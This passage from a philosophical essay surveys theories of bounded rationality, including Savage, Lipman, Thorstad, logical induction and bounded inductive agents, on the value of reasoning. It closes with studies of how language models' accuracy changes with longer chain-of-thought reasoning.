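4. A bounded agent cannot complete an endless series of calculations, so she may not reason at all.

In 1967, Leonard Savage pointed out that expected utility theory requires someone who bets on a remote digit of pi to compute it, even if the computation costs more than the prize. He asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, or whether that would "entail paradox". Lipman (1991) opens *How to Decide How to Decide How to* with this question and notes that Hacking's theory was a reply to it.

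### When calculating costs more than it saves

Even a few levels of such reasoning can do harm. Suppose the mathematician has solved a routine equation and can check her solution, which takes time worth 0.2 units. The check will save her 0.5 units on average if the equation is error-prone, and only 0.1 if it is not. She thinks the two cases are equally likely. Finding out whether the equation is error-prone would take time worth 0.08 units, and she could then check only if it is. She could also first spend time worth 0.04 units working out whether this is worth finding out.

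| What she does | Average gain after all costs |
|---|---|
| Leaves the equation unchecked | 0 |
| Checks it straight away | 0.10 |
| Finds out the kind, then checks only if it is error-prone | 0.07 |
| Works out that finding out the kind isn't worthwhile, then checks | 0.06 |

Knowing the kind would raise her average gain from 0.10 to 0.15, but finding it out takes 0.08 units, which is more than the 0.05 she would gain. In the last row she works this out and avoids the mistake, but the calculation uses 0.04 units and avoids a loss of only 0.03, so she ends up worse off than if she had made the mistake. If she did three calculations of this size before checking, they would use 0.12 units, and she would have done better to leave the equation unchecked.

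### Counting the cost of thinking

In 1971 I. J. Good distinguished two types of rationality. Russell and Subramanian explain the difference in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*. An agent with type I rationality takes the act with the highest expected utility, no matter how much calculation it takes to find. An agent with type II rationality maximizes expected utility "taking into account deliberation costs".

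It is less clear what a type II agent chooses among. Russell and Subramanian take Good to mean all possible courses of deliberation about a single decision. In chess with a time limit for each move, a type II player would examine whichever positions lead it to the best move in the time available. But working out which positions those are may take much longer than examining them. Good suggested a fairly simple way to choose them, but it is far from optimal, so a player who has to find the best deliberation for this one move could not justify using it. Read this way, type II rationality accounts for the effort of thinking about the move but not the effort of choosing what to think about. The optimal policies that Hay and colleagues studied also leave out the effort of choosing.

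Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, have the agent choose a whole algorithm. In their example, someone must say whether a number is prime. A correct answer pays $1,000, a wrong one loses $1,000, and passing pays $1. If she thinks both answers equally likely, guessing is worth nothing on average, so she should pass unless she has a good enough algorithm. The expected utility of an algorithm M is

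sum over states s of P(s) × u(s, M's output in s, M's complexity in s).

Complexity can measure running time, memory, or even how hard M is to think of. The agent may be unsure whether the number is prime, what M will answer and how long M will take, so some of the states are logically impossible, like some of Hacking's personally possible worlds.

This lets us put a value on help with reasoning. Suppose a safe holds a secret worth $1 million, its combination has 40 binary digits, and you have time to try 2²⁰ combinations. Your chance of opening it is about one in a million, so the attempt is worth about 95 cents. If you learn the first 20 digits, you can try every remaining combination and are certain to succeed. But the digits contain no information about the secret, so they would have no value if you calculated the value of information using only the possible secrets. A hint that narrows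 the search for a proof can be valuable in the same way.

Halpern and Pass acknowledge that their agent must use computation to calculate the probabilities of claims such as "this program will halt within 10,000 steps". They suggest letting the algorithms compute the probabilities and utilities as well, but then it is unclear which choice would be optimal for an agent that has not yet computed them. Their theory therefore accounts for the resources used to run an algorithm but not those used to decide which one to run.

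### Lipman's hierarchy of options

Lipman tries to include every level of deliberation in a single decision problem. Suppose you can take either $100 or a mystery prize, which is nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 otherwise. Lipman starts with these two acts and adds further options in stages:

1. You are unsure what the prize is, so you could also try to compute it, by hand or on a calculator.
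2. You are unsure about these new options too, since your calculator may not be able to handle the number. So you could buy a book of algorithms or learn a programming language.
3. You may be unsure which book to buy, and there are ways to look into that as well.

Lipman asks whether this process ever reaches a complete set, one that contains every way of reducing your uncertainty about the options in it. The finite stages are generally not enough. A procedure might use a computation from the first stage, then one from the second, and so on without end, so it would not appear at any finite stage. Lipman therefore adds a stage after all the finite ones and continues from there. The process eventually reaches a complete set if there is a limit, possibly infinite, on how many aspects of your uncertainty a single computation can draw on.

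Lipman argues that because your options include every way you could think harder about your choice, we can only assume that you take whichever option seems best to you. An economist can therefore, without contradiction, describe a limited reasoner as choosing the best decision procedure.

This solves a problem for the economist but gives the reasoner little guidance. The economist builds the hierarchy, and the reasoner never has to think it through. Lipman proves that a complete set exists but doesn't show how to construct it. The theory also takes the reasoner's initial impressions as given, however mistaken they are. The mathematician who was 90 percent sure, for no good reason, that a distant digit of pi was a 7 could satisfy it just by acting on that impression. Lipman also notes that no procedure can resolve the uncertainty about itself, so the reasoner always has some uncertainty left.

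### Judging the program

So far each computation has reduced the agent's utility. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (2013) describes another approach, which limits how much computation the agent can do but doesn't penalize computation within that limit. Russell and Subramanian's theory takes the limits of a particular computer as given. A program is bounded optimal for that computer if no other program the computer can run would do better on average across a given range of environments.

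A chess program that searched until it found the perfect move might take 10⁵⁰ times too long, and would lose on time. But a computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold only a finite number of programs, and at least one of them has the best expected results under tournament rules. So, unlike type II rationality, bounded optimality is a standard that some program always meets.

In one case that Russell and Subramanian solve, each available method has an average quality q and a running time t, and each unit of time lowers the value of the result by c. The best program runs the method with the highest q − ct. If the mathematician often has to solve equations like the one above, the best of her four policies is likewise to check every equation straight away. She then doesn't calculate whether to check, so the regress doesn't start. If finding out the kind took only 0.03 units, it would be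 better to do that first, for an average gain of 0.12.

Russell and Subramanian leave the task of finding the best program to the designer. The designer's search also takes time, but it can save more than it takes if the program is used many times. Suppose the mathematician has been identifying the kind of every equation, and spends 1 unit discovering that she would do better to check them all. She saves 0.03 units on each later equation, so she makes up the 1 unit by the 34th.

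Bounded optimality is no help with a single logical question. As Halpern and Pass point out, either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" will immediately give the right answer to whether a given number is prime. No program could beat the one that is right, yet it does no reasoning. A program has to reason only if it will face more questions than it can store answers to. To judge how the mathematician spends an hour on her lemma, we therefore have to treat the lemma as one of a class. Her prospects may look good among lemmas in number theory but poor among lemmas she has already failed to prove twice.

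### Rational methods and irrational choices

The best program overall may still do badly on a particular question. *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* (Thorstad 2022) discusses this problem together with the regress. Someone booking a hotel for a conference decides to take the first room she finds that costs less than $150, is within five miles, and has at least three stars and breakfast. This is a sensible way to save time, but it leads her to reject an excellent $100 room six miles away and book a barely satisfactory one near the top of her price range. The economist Frank Knight wrote in 1921 that "the rational thing to do is to be irrational" when deliberation takes more effort than it is worth.

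Most theorists of bounded rationality avoid this paradox by counting an act as rational if it results from rational deliberation. Thorstad objects with a simple logical question. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many intelligent people use a shortcut that replaces "$1.00 more than the ball" with "$1.00", and they conclude that the ball costs 10 cents, although it costs 5.

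To avoid all such errors, people would have to distrust every shortcut, including the reliable ones, and that would take far too much effort. So someone who gives the wrong answer may still be monitoring her thinking rationally. If rational monitoring made her answer rational too, it would be rational to believe that the ball costs 10 cents, and Thorstad thinks it clearly isn't.

Other philosophers lower the standard, so that any satisfactory choice is rational. Elster hoped this would stop the regress, because at some level a person could settle for something good enough. Thorstad replies that people can also deliberate about what counts as good enough and in what order to consider the options, so the regress continues. The lower standard also permits a home seller to refuse a higher price that she could get without delay or risk.

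Thorstad's own solution is to judge each level separately, as the focal point view does with beliefs and inquiries. The traveler's irrational booking is then no more paradoxical than the lifeguard's mistake. A person faces several decision problems, such as what to do, how to decide what to do, and how to choose a way of deciding. Each can have a rational solution without the person first solving the problem above it. People probably have real options only at the first few levels. If someone could deliberate at the twelfth, the rational choice might well be not to. Even at the lower levels, people need not calculate, because they can rely on feelings about how their thinking is going.

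A drawback is that the traveler can satisfy both standards only by luck. If she uses the rational method, she books the wrong room, and finding the right one would take a longer search than is rational. This seems acceptable as long as the verdict on her booking is meant to assess the booking, not to guide her search.

### Inquiry judged by its consequences

Thorstad (2024), in *Inquiry Under Bounds*, develops this into a theory of rational inquiry, the "reason-responsive consequentialist view". Its main claims are:

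- A step in an inquiry is right if and only if it is the best one available. How good it is depends on what it promotes, which can include knowledge and understanding as well as practical benefits.
- It is rational if and only if it is right and the inquirer takes it in response to the reasons she has.
- Her reasons depend on her total evidence, rather than on what she believes or on what is actually true.

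Suppose a mathematician should reread a proof twice, given her evidence about how often she makes mistakes. She is rational if she rereads it twice because of that evidence, but if she does so because two is her lucky number, she does the right thing without being rational in doing it.

In a series of blog posts also called *Inquiry under bounds*, Thorstad gives three arguments for the view. One is that any theory of bounded rationality should explain how to make tradeoffs and when higher stakes call for more thought. It should also explain why someone is wrong to assume that a woman in a boardroom is a secretary, but does nothing wrong in assuming that a tree in his home town is a pine. A consequentialist can explain the difference by the harm each mistake would do.

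Another argument for the view is that it explains norms that other theories struggle to explain, including how much logic a person ought to know. Like Pettigrew, Thorstad makes this depend on the benefits and drawbacks of reasoning. The example is chess, whose rules determine the result of perfect play although nobody can compute it.

The remaining argument is that many apparent errors come from sensible methods. Someone who doesn't know when George Washington was born might start from 1776 and adjust for what she knows about his age. Her estimate will probably be close, though it will tend to err toward 1776. Thorstad argues that accepting this bias to get a quick answer can be fully rational.

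These arguments support consequentialism about inquiry in general, so Pettigrew could use much of them too. The two views differ over the mathematician who is 90 percent sure that her digit is a 7. Pettigrew uses her actual credences, which make checking hardly worth anything, but Thorstad uses her evidence, which gives her no reason to favor a 7, so he can say she ought to check before betting.

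In a symposium on the book at Syndicate, Alexandra Peláez objects that an inquiry can be good or bad as an inquiry, whatever its practical value. Investigating a conspiracy theory may be a waste of time, but the investigator can still weigh the counterevidence carefully or carelessly. Thorstad replies that this is compatible with the book. An inquiry may be good of its kind, and inquiry may even have a built-in aim, but neither settles how anyone ought to inquire. Similarly, a proof of a pointless disjunction can be flawless as a proof, but that doesn't settle whether anyone ought to have worked on it.

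Z Quanbeck argues that the theory is too demanding to support Thorstad's defense of ordinary reasoning. If the welfare of all sentient creatures counts, hardly anyone pursues the best inquiries they could. Anchoring on 1776 may be an efficient way to estimate Washington's birth date, but estimating it may still be a poor use of time. Quanbeck therefore proposes recognizing several kinds of rationality, so that an inquiry can be epistemically rational, or rational as a means to the person's own goals, without being the best thing to do.

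Thorstad answers that any theory that requires the best option is hard to follow, and that people can often find a good option even when they can't find the best. Recognizing more kinds of rationality might also make rationality more demanding, since purely epistemic rationality could require people to read philosophy while brushing their teeth, as Derek Parfit did. This is a fair point about demandingness, but it doesn't fully restore the defense of ordinary reasoning. Showing that a method is efficient only requires comparing it with other ways of answering the same question. On Thorstad's view, a rational inquirer must also have chosen the right question, and much of pure mathematics might fail that test.

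Jeremy Shipley accepts the theory but suggests that practical concerns can affect how much evidence a justified belief requires. Thorstad takes no side on this, because the theory concerns inquiry and leaves the norms of belief open.

### A standard for inquirers and a procedure for inquiry

The regress argument assumes that a reasoner may reason only if she has already worked out that it is worthwhile. Thorstad and Pettigrew need only the claim that the reasoning must *be* worthwhile. We can evaluate her by that standard without requiring her to calculate anything first. The mathematician who checks every equation by habit can meet the standard without ever applying it, and a colleague with more time could work out afterwards whether she met it.

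A reasoner can also avoid the regress by actually following a procedure, provided that some of its steps need no prior calculation. Weatherson (2024), in *Ties*, gives the example of David, who is buying groceries on his way home. He checks the date on the milk and opens the egg carton to look for cracks, but he takes the nearest can of chickpeas and ignores the risk that it is bad. Weatherson argues that this is rational even if it fails to maximize expected utility, because the effort saved in choosing can be worth a slightly worse outcome. Similarly, a mathematician can start on a lemma by testing small cases simply because she always does.

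The regress refutes only a procedure that requires a calculation before every step. The standard also needs probabilities, and for logical questions it is unclear where they should come from. If we judge a reasoner by the facts alone, the best thing she can do is write down the right answer without thinking. If we use her own credences, being unreasonably confident is enough to justify not checking. Thorstad avoids both results by appealing to her total evidence, but that evidence includes the axioms, which settle every digit of pi. If it supports everything that follows from it, she never has a reason to compute anything, and the standard again assumes logical omniscience. Thorstad therefore needs an account of what evidence supports for someone who has not yet done the reasoning.

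Her record with similar questions seems the most promising source, if she can tell which questions are similar without solving them. She can keep such a record with little effort. Suppose that after every 100 equations she spends 0.3 units reviewing whether her habit of checking them has been worthwhile, which averages 0.003 units per equation. If she also spent 0.3 units reviewing her reviews after every 100 of them, and so on through every level, the total would still be only about 0.00303 units per equation. But the first review comes after the hundredth equation, so she has to begin with a habit that she has not yet justified.

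## What logical induction leaves open

A reasoner needs credences about questions she has not yet answered, and her record with similar questions seemed the best source for them. Logical induction makes this idea precise. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, presents it as one way to assign something like probabilities to statements that an agent has neither proved nor disproved. Logical induction does this well, but it leaves open which statements the agent should try to prove.

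### Credences as prices

Garrabrant and colleagues describe a reasoner's credences as prices in a stock market:

- Each sentence of a formal language has a share, worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false.
- Every day the reasoner sets a price for each share, which is its credence in the sentence. It must buy or sell at that price.
- A separate program, the deductive process, supplies a growing list of proved sentences. By day n, for example, it might have listed every theorem of arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters.
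- Traders are programs that look at the prices so far and decide what to buy and sell. Only efficient traders count, meaning those whose running time on day n is at most a polynomial in n.

A trader may hold shares in sentences that nobody has proved or refuted yet. Garrabrant and colleagues value these shares under every assignment of truth values that respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes the sentences proved so far true. Many of these assignments are logically impossible, like some of Hacking's personally possible worlds. A trader exploits the reasoner if the value of the trader's holdings, across all days and all the assignments allowed on each day, never falls below some fixed amount but has no upper limit. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no efficient trader can exploit.

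Suppose a reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader is never more than $4.50 behind, the amount it has spent by day 9. On day 10 it holds ten shares worth $1 each, so it is $5 ahead, and it gains another 50 cents every day after that. The reasoner is therefore not a logical inductor.

A trader can also profit from sentences that are never proved. Suppose the deductive process proves "A or B" but never proves or refutes A or B alone. If A costs 20 cents and B costs 30, ten shares of each cost $5 and are worth at least $10 in every world consistent with what has been proved. A reasoner that kept offering these prices would lose without limit.

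This standard is weaker than that of the usual Dutch book argument, where the bookmaker only needs to know a logical fact that the reasoner doesn't. Here the bookmaker must be an efficient program, and a single win is not enough.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for any deductive process, some program computes a logical inductor. Their algorithm gives each efficient trader a budget, combines the traders into one large trader, and sets each day's prices so that this trader can gain almost nothing. Such prices exist because traders' orders must change continuously with prices. Without this rule, a trader could buy the sentence "my price today is less than 50 cents" at any price below 50 cents and sell it at any other, and no price would stop the trading. A trader whose orders change continuously from buying to selling must do neither at some price in between.

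### Patterns that outrun proof

Suppose a program outputs 0, 1 or 2 for every input, but the axioms do not imply this general law. Each case can be proved by running the program, but the program is so slow that the run on the nth input finishes years after day n. A logical inductor's price on day n for "the nth output is 0, 1 or 2" still approaches $1 as n grows.

To see why, suppose the price were below 90 cents on infinitely many of those days. A trader could buy one share at such a price, wait for the proof, and then buy another. It would never have more than 90 cents at risk and would gain at least 10 cents each time, so it would exploit the reasoner. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who might come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

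If no efficient method predicts the distant digits of pi, a logical inductor's prices for claims that such a digit is a 7 approach 10 cents. The prices do not simply follow the share of similar sentences that have turned out to be true. For example, a list of sentences might be divided into blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, with every sentence in a block claiming that the same very distant digit of pi is even. If the block of 1,000 is true, at least 90 percent of the first 1,111 sentences are true. But the next 10,000 sentences all depend on one new digit, so they are as likely to be all false as all true. A logical inductor's prices for the sentences on this list approach 50 cents, again assuming that the digits are hard to predict.

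Thorstad's theory of inquiry lacked an account of what credences are reasonable for someone who hasn't yet done the reasoning, and logical induction partly supplies one.

### The order of the proofs

The mathematician with one free hour wants to know what to prove. A logical inductor doesn't make this choice, because a deductive process supplies its theorems. Suppose one process works toward her lemma, while another lists a trillion sums like 1 + 1 = 2 first. Both eventually list the same theorems, and there is a logical inductor for each. The logical induction criterion does not favor the first process, so an agent that controlled its own theorem prover would need some other reason to prefer it.

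A logical inductor can anticipate theorems long before their proofs arrive, but this result covers only long-run behavior on lists of sentences that an efficient program can generate. For a single lemma, the guarantee is just that its price eventually approaches $1 if it is a theorem. This is little help to a reasoner who has only an hour, so the order in which they take up questions can still matter.

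The algorithm also depends on the order in which it admits traders, which the programmer chooses. On day n, only the first n traders on a fixed list take part, and each trader's weight in the large trader is half that of the one before. A trader that could detect a pattern relevant to the lemma may be fifth on the list or five-trillionth. Garrabrant and colleagues note that the algorithm's running time depends heavily on this order.

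### Guarantees without deadlines

When a logical inductor's price approaches the right value, there may be no way to work out how long that will take. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can compute, for every theorem and every margin, a day after which the theorem's price stays within that margin of $1. Suppose there were such a program. Then:

1. Take any sentence, search for a proof of it, and watch its price in the meantime.
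2. If the sentence is a theorem, the search will find a proof.
3. If it isn't, its price approaches some limit below $1. So the price will eventually be too low on a day by which, according to the program, a theorem's price would have been higher.
4. One of these two things must happen, so this method would always reveal whether a sentence is a theorem. For theories that can describe computer programs, no method can do that.

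A reasoner who waits for a price to settle therefore can't, in general, calculate how long to wait.

The criterion also puts no limit on how bad the credences are over any finite period. If we set all of a logical inductor's prices to zero on day 23, it is still a logical inductor. A trader can make a lot of money that day, but only a finite amount, and exploitation requires unlimited profit. The same is true if we ruin the prices on the first million days.

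It follows that any finite list of prices could be the beginning of a logical inductor. The mathematician who is 90 percent sure, for no good reason, that a distant digit is a 7 does not violate the criterion, even if she keeps that credence all her life. She could also spend her whole career adding small numbers without violating it, because nothing she does in a finite number of days is enough to violate it.

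The criterion may still help people design good methods for assigning credences. Garrabrant and colleagues compare it to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction. No computer can carry out that theory, but its idea of consulting many experts, rewarding the accurate ones and penalizing complexity is now common in machine learning. But the logical induction criterion is a standard for an endless sequence of credences, so we can't use it to judge what somebody did in an hour.

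Some sentences raise a different difficulty because no finite computation could verify or refute them directly. For example, "some whole number is at least as large as every whole number" is false, but it looks true if we check only the numbers up to t, because t itself qualifies. Checking a larger range gives the same wrong answer. This sentence has an easy disproof, but others of the same form may not. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) uses an example like this to show that bets on ever larger finite ranges are not a satisfactory substitute for bets on such sentences. A solution would improve an agent's credences about these questions, but the agent would still have to decide which of them to work on.

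### Trusting later credences

One group of results looks more relevant to the value of reasoning, because it concerns what a logical inductor expects its later credences to be. For sentences from an efficiently generated list, the inductor's credence today approaches the credence it expects, on average, to have on a chosen later day.

That alone would not make it sensible to wait for the later credences. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a reasoner with credence 0.5 in a sentence. The reasoner is sure that it will soon work out the truth and then adopt credence 0 if the sentence is true and 1 if it is false. Its expected later credence is 0.5, so it meets the condition, but its expected Brier inaccuracy will rise from 0.25 to 1.

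The self-trust theorem excludes such cases in the long run. Suppose a share in a sentence costs p, and the reasoner plans to wait until the later day and buy the share only if its credence is then above p. Let B be 1 if it will buy and 0 if it won't, and let T be 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false. Then, with an error that shrinks to zero as the days go by, the theorem is:

expected value of (B × T) ≥ p × (expected value of B)

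The left side is what the reasoner now expects to receive under this plan, and the right side is what it expects to pay, so it does not expect to lose money by acting on its later credence. The backwards reasoner fails this test. If the price is 0.6, it will buy the share only if the sentence is false, so it expects to pay 0.30 and receive nothing.

The same theorem applied to the sentence's negation implies that waiting is also at least as good as buying the share now. Suppose a reasoner has credence 0.5 and expects it to become either 0.9 or 0.1, with equal probability. At a price of 0.6, the expected value of buying now is −0.10, that of declining is 0, and that of waiting is 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.6) = 0.15. For a single bet of this kind, self-trust therefore amounts to a value-of-information theorem. It also closely resembles Levinstein's condition for expecting later credences to be more accurate.

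In the exact theorem, B rises gradually from 0 to 1 as the later credence moves just above p. The rise is gradual because of sentences such as "my credence in this sentence on that day will be less than 0.5". If the reasoner could suppose that its later credence will be exactly 0.5, it could infer that the sentence is false, and it would be right not to defer to that credence. The gradual version gives the reasoner only a slightly blurred view of its later credence, which avoids the problem.

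But the theorem compares credences on two dates and doesn't compare ways of spending the time between them. The inductor that waits for a trillion sums and the one whose deductive process goes straight to the lemma both satisfy it. Like Skyrms's condition M, the theorem also holds when further thought is certain to leave the credence unchanged, so it doesn't show how much the thinking will help.

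Self-trust also gives no reason to stop thinking, because the theorem applies to tomorrow's credences and to those exponentially far in the future, with no penalty for the delay.

### Steering a logical inductor

Garrabrant and colleagues list decision rationality among the properties people have wanted from a theory of logical uncertainty, and they trace the demand to Savage in 1967. An algorithm has this property if it can concentrate on the claims that matter for a decision and reason about them as efficiently as its resources allow. They acknowledge that their own algorithm lacks this property and does not "think about what to think about". For example, someone curious about Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, has no obvious way to direct the algorithm toward sentences that bear on it.

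"Logical Induction" suggests that a separate program could allocate the computing time. The program would consult a partly trained logical inductor about which facts are likely to be related to Goldbach's conjecture, and would train the inductor further when that seemed the best use of its time. The paper calls this idea purely speculative.

Russell and Wefald's metareasoning seems a natural choice for that separate program. Valuing a computation requires probabilities for its possible results, and claims about those results are themselves logical sentences. A logical inductor assigns a probability to "A search of the first million cases will find a counterexample" as it does to any other sentence. For example, given a list of programs that never halt, the probability it assigns to "the nth program halts within f(n) steps" approaches zero for any computable f, however fast it grows. A reasoner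 with these probabilities would see little point in running such a program for another hour.

*Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) develops metareasoning for procedures that matter only through the final decision. If the final credences are scored logarithmically, the value of one more computation, ignoring any later ones, is the mutual information between its result and the answer. This is how much the agent expects the result to reduce its uncertainty about the answer. For the first row of Jonas's truth table, it is about 0.07 bits. A logical inductor could in principle supply the probabilities this calculation needs.

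Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm's running time "abysmal", so in practice, using it to work out whether a ten-minute test is worthwhile could take far longer than the test.

Another problem is that if a reasoner follows a fixed program, whether it will run a given test is itself a logical fact. To estimate the value of a test it won't run, it has to suppose something logically false. People often do this easily. In 1993, a mathematician could have said that if Fermat's last theorem were false, some elliptic curves would not be modular. Once the theorem was proved, anything could be derived from its being false. Garrabrant and colleagues think that a logical inductor probably gives sensible answers to such questions before the supposition is refuted, but they can't guarantee it.

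Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, explain that for related reasons an agent can't simply maximize expected utility with a logical inductor's credences. Occasional random choices would avoid the problem, but they don't think rationality should require anyone to choose at random.

### Promises and tests

Their own theory is about choices rather than credences. In each round, an agent faces a list of options, picks one and receives a reward between 0 and 1. A large set of hypotheses competes to guide it. Each hypothesis is a program that recommends an option and names the reward it should bring, which Oesterheld and colleagues call its promise. The agent also makes an estimate of its reward in each round. It is a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two requirements:

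- In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than the rewards it gets.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must have tested it by following its recommendations. In those tests, the rewards must have fallen short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

So the agent can keep turning down an attractive promise only if it has evidence that the hypothesis breaks its promises.

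Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, but no more than its current wealth. The highest bidder chooses the option, pays its bid and keeps the reward. Suppose a hypothesis starts with 2 units of wealth and promises 0.9 but earns only 0.5. It loses 0.4 each time it wins, so after three wins it has 0.8 units and can no longer bid 0.9. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance each round. The allowances shrink, but they add up to infinity, so no hypothesis is permanently excluded.

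Suppose the agent must repeatedly choose between a bet that pays the value of a distant binary digit of pi, 0 or 1, and a sure amount x that varies from round to round. One hypothesis always recommends the sure amount and promises a reward of exactly x. Since this promise is always kept, the agent's estimate of its reward must be at least x in all but finitely many rounds. Other hypotheses recommend the bet and promise slightly less than 0.5. If nobody can predict the digits efficiently, the bet pays more on average than these hypotheses promise, so the estimate must also be at least 0.5 in the limit. The agent's rewards can match these estimates on average only if it nearly always bets when x is below 0.5 and takes the sure amount when x is above it.

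The tests help an agent choose computations, because it learns little about a method of reasoning that it never uses. If a method promises more than the agent expects to get, the agent can't reject it forever without testing it.

### Computations among the options

The theory lets us include computations among the agent's options, but the agent aims only at the reward for the current round, and a computation usually brings its benefit later.

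Suppose rounds come in groups of five. In the first round of each group, the agent can either take a safe option worth 0.5 or settle a lemma, which earns nothing in that round. If it settles the lemma, an option worth 1 is available in each of the other four rounds. Otherwise, the best option in those rounds is worth 0.5. The agent can therefore earn 4 per group by settling the lemma, but only 2.5 by taking the safe option.

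A boundedly rational inductive agent will nearly always take the safe option, so it averages 0.5 per round when it could average 0.8. Consider a hypothesis that recommends the option with the highest immediate reward in every round and promises exactly that reward. The promised reward always arrives, so from some point on the agent's estimates must be at least as high as the promises. If the agent went on settling lemmas in, say, a tenth of the groups, it would get nothing in rounds where its estimate was at least 0.5. It couldn't make up the difference in other rounds, because its estimates there would be at least as high as the best available reward. Its estimates would therefore be too high on average, which contradicts the theory.

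The remedy is to treat each group as a single round and let the agent choose between whole plans, "settle the lemma first" and "never settle it". Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the agent can efficiently identify an option guaranteed to bring at least a certain reward, its long-run average reward will be at least that high. An agent that chooses between plans would therefore average 0.8 per round. This result applies to allocating reasoning, but somebody has to decide in advance what counts as a round and which plans are available.

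The rewards also don't account for the computation needed to run the auction. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, an agent that considers every hypothesis computable within a given time limit cannot itself run within that limit. The factor by which it exceeds the limit can grow arbitrarily slowly, but the agent never evaluates whether the extra time was well spent. Each hypothesis can also use any amount of computation within the limit without lowering its reward. Bounded optimality similarly doesn't penalize computation that the machine can finish in time.

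### Ten hours on one computer

Oesterheld and colleagues write that a theory of how best to use ten hours on a particular computer to solve any given problem "cannot exist", and they consider the hope for one naive. They instead require only that an agent facing a sequence of problems learn to choose well in the long run. Under this requirement, a rational agent must eventually treat unpredictable binary digits of pi as even bets, but it need not do so at the start.

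They state the impossibility without proving it, and its plausibility depends on what "any given problem" means. If it means each question taken alone, the theory would have to supply the answers itself, since the best program for a single yes-or-no question, as Halpern and Pass pointed out, just prints the right one. But for a class of problems, Hay and colleagues' account already defines the best policy if the agent has probabilities for what each computation will reveal, though finding that policy may take too long.

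An agent that learns from experience does not need those probabilities from the start, but there is no general limit on how long it may take to learn enough. A program that solves thousands of similar equations a day may learn which methods are worth its time. The mathematician has one lemma and one hour, so she has to judge which of her past problems the lemma resembles.

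## How AI systems divide their reasoning

Researchers can measure how well a language model uses its effort because it answers huge numbers of questions, whereas the mathematician has only one lemma to judge by. A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Its effort is easy to count in tokens, the words and fragments of words it produces. It must stop reasoning about each question at some point, and when several questions share a token limit, it must divide its tokens among them. Some systems also generate the questions they work on.

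### Longer reasoning and worse answers

Longer reasoning has generally made language models better at hard problems, but it can make them worse at easy ones. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, built tasks to find out where this happens. In one task, where the answer is always 2, the model reads that you have an apple and an orange, then irrelevant statements about probabilities, then a question about how many fruits you have.

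In one setup, the researchers asked the models for a set amount of reasoning. Claude Opus 4 was right almost every time with no reasoning, but only 85 to 90 percent of the time with long reasoning. When the irrelevant material in the question was Python code instead of probabilities, its accuracy fell to about 80 percent. OpenAI's o3 was steadier, and on the Python version it improved with longer reasoning. In another setup, the models reasoned for as long as they liked, and the researchers ranked five answers to each question by length. With five irrelevant statements in the question, DeepSeek R1 was right about 70 percent of the time in its shortest answers and 30 percent in its longest.

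Correct reasoning can lower anyone's accuracy on a single question, as it did for Jonas partway through his truth table. A drop in average accuracy over 2,500 questions is harder to justify, because thinking should not make a reasoner less accurate on average if its credences suit the questions it gets. But Gema and colleagues designed these questions to mislead, and a model trained on puzzles where every number matters might reasonably treat the probabilities as relevant. Longer reasoning did not cause a similar drop on standard arithmetic tests.

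Another of their tasks, in which models predicted students' grades from their habits, supports this reading. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on hours of study, which best predict the real grades, and more on sleep and stress. This problem largely disappeared when the researchers included a few students' actual grades in the question.

### Hard questions draw long answers

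Comparisons of long and short answers can exaggerate how much length harms accuracy, because models write more when they are struggling. Comparing answers to the same question removes differences between questions, but some attempts still start worse than others. *Re²* (2026) collected 128 answers to each problem and found that longer answers to the same problem were less accurate. Poor starts seem to explain much of this, since they make a model both write more and fail more often.

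Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, compared pairs of answers that followed the same plan, one at least one and a half times as long as the other. For the model Qwen3-4B, the raw correlation between length and accuracy was −0.25, but it vanished when the plan was held constant. Across 13 independently trained reasoning models, the longer answers to a set of mathematics problems were only 0.5 percentage points less accurate. For five models from DeepSeek's R1-Distill family, they were 1.9 points more accurate. Using the extra text to check the work helped, but using it to restate or elaborate a step made no difference.

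This comparison uses only pairs with the same plan, so it misses one way that long reasoning can do harm. A model that has reached the right answer may keep thinking, switch to another plan and get the question wrong. To find such cases, researchers have to vary the length of the reasoning themselves.

The experiments in *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) controlled how long a model thought by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop early and cutting it off at a set limit, which ranged from 500 to 16,000 tokens. More thinking corrected more answers than it spoiled up to about 7,000 tokens, after which the reverse was true. The turning point came sooner on easier problems. This is better evidence that length itself does harm, although a model forced to continue may think differently from one that continues unprompted.

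A related method is to ask for an answer at several points during the reasoning. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) reports results for six models, which used about 8,300 tokens per question on average. About 64 percent of their thinking came after their accuracy had peaked, and their final accuracy was 5.6 to 13.4 points below the peak. A stopping rule probably could not recover all of the lost accuracy, because the researchers located each peak in hindsight and chance alone would produce some peaks.

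The effect of longer reasoning also depends on whether the question has an answer. In the experiment in *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026), models that answered directly recognized that a question was undetermined 77 percent of the time. With the longest assigned reasoning, this fell to 62 percent. On questions that had an answer, assigned reasoning changed accuracy by less than two points.

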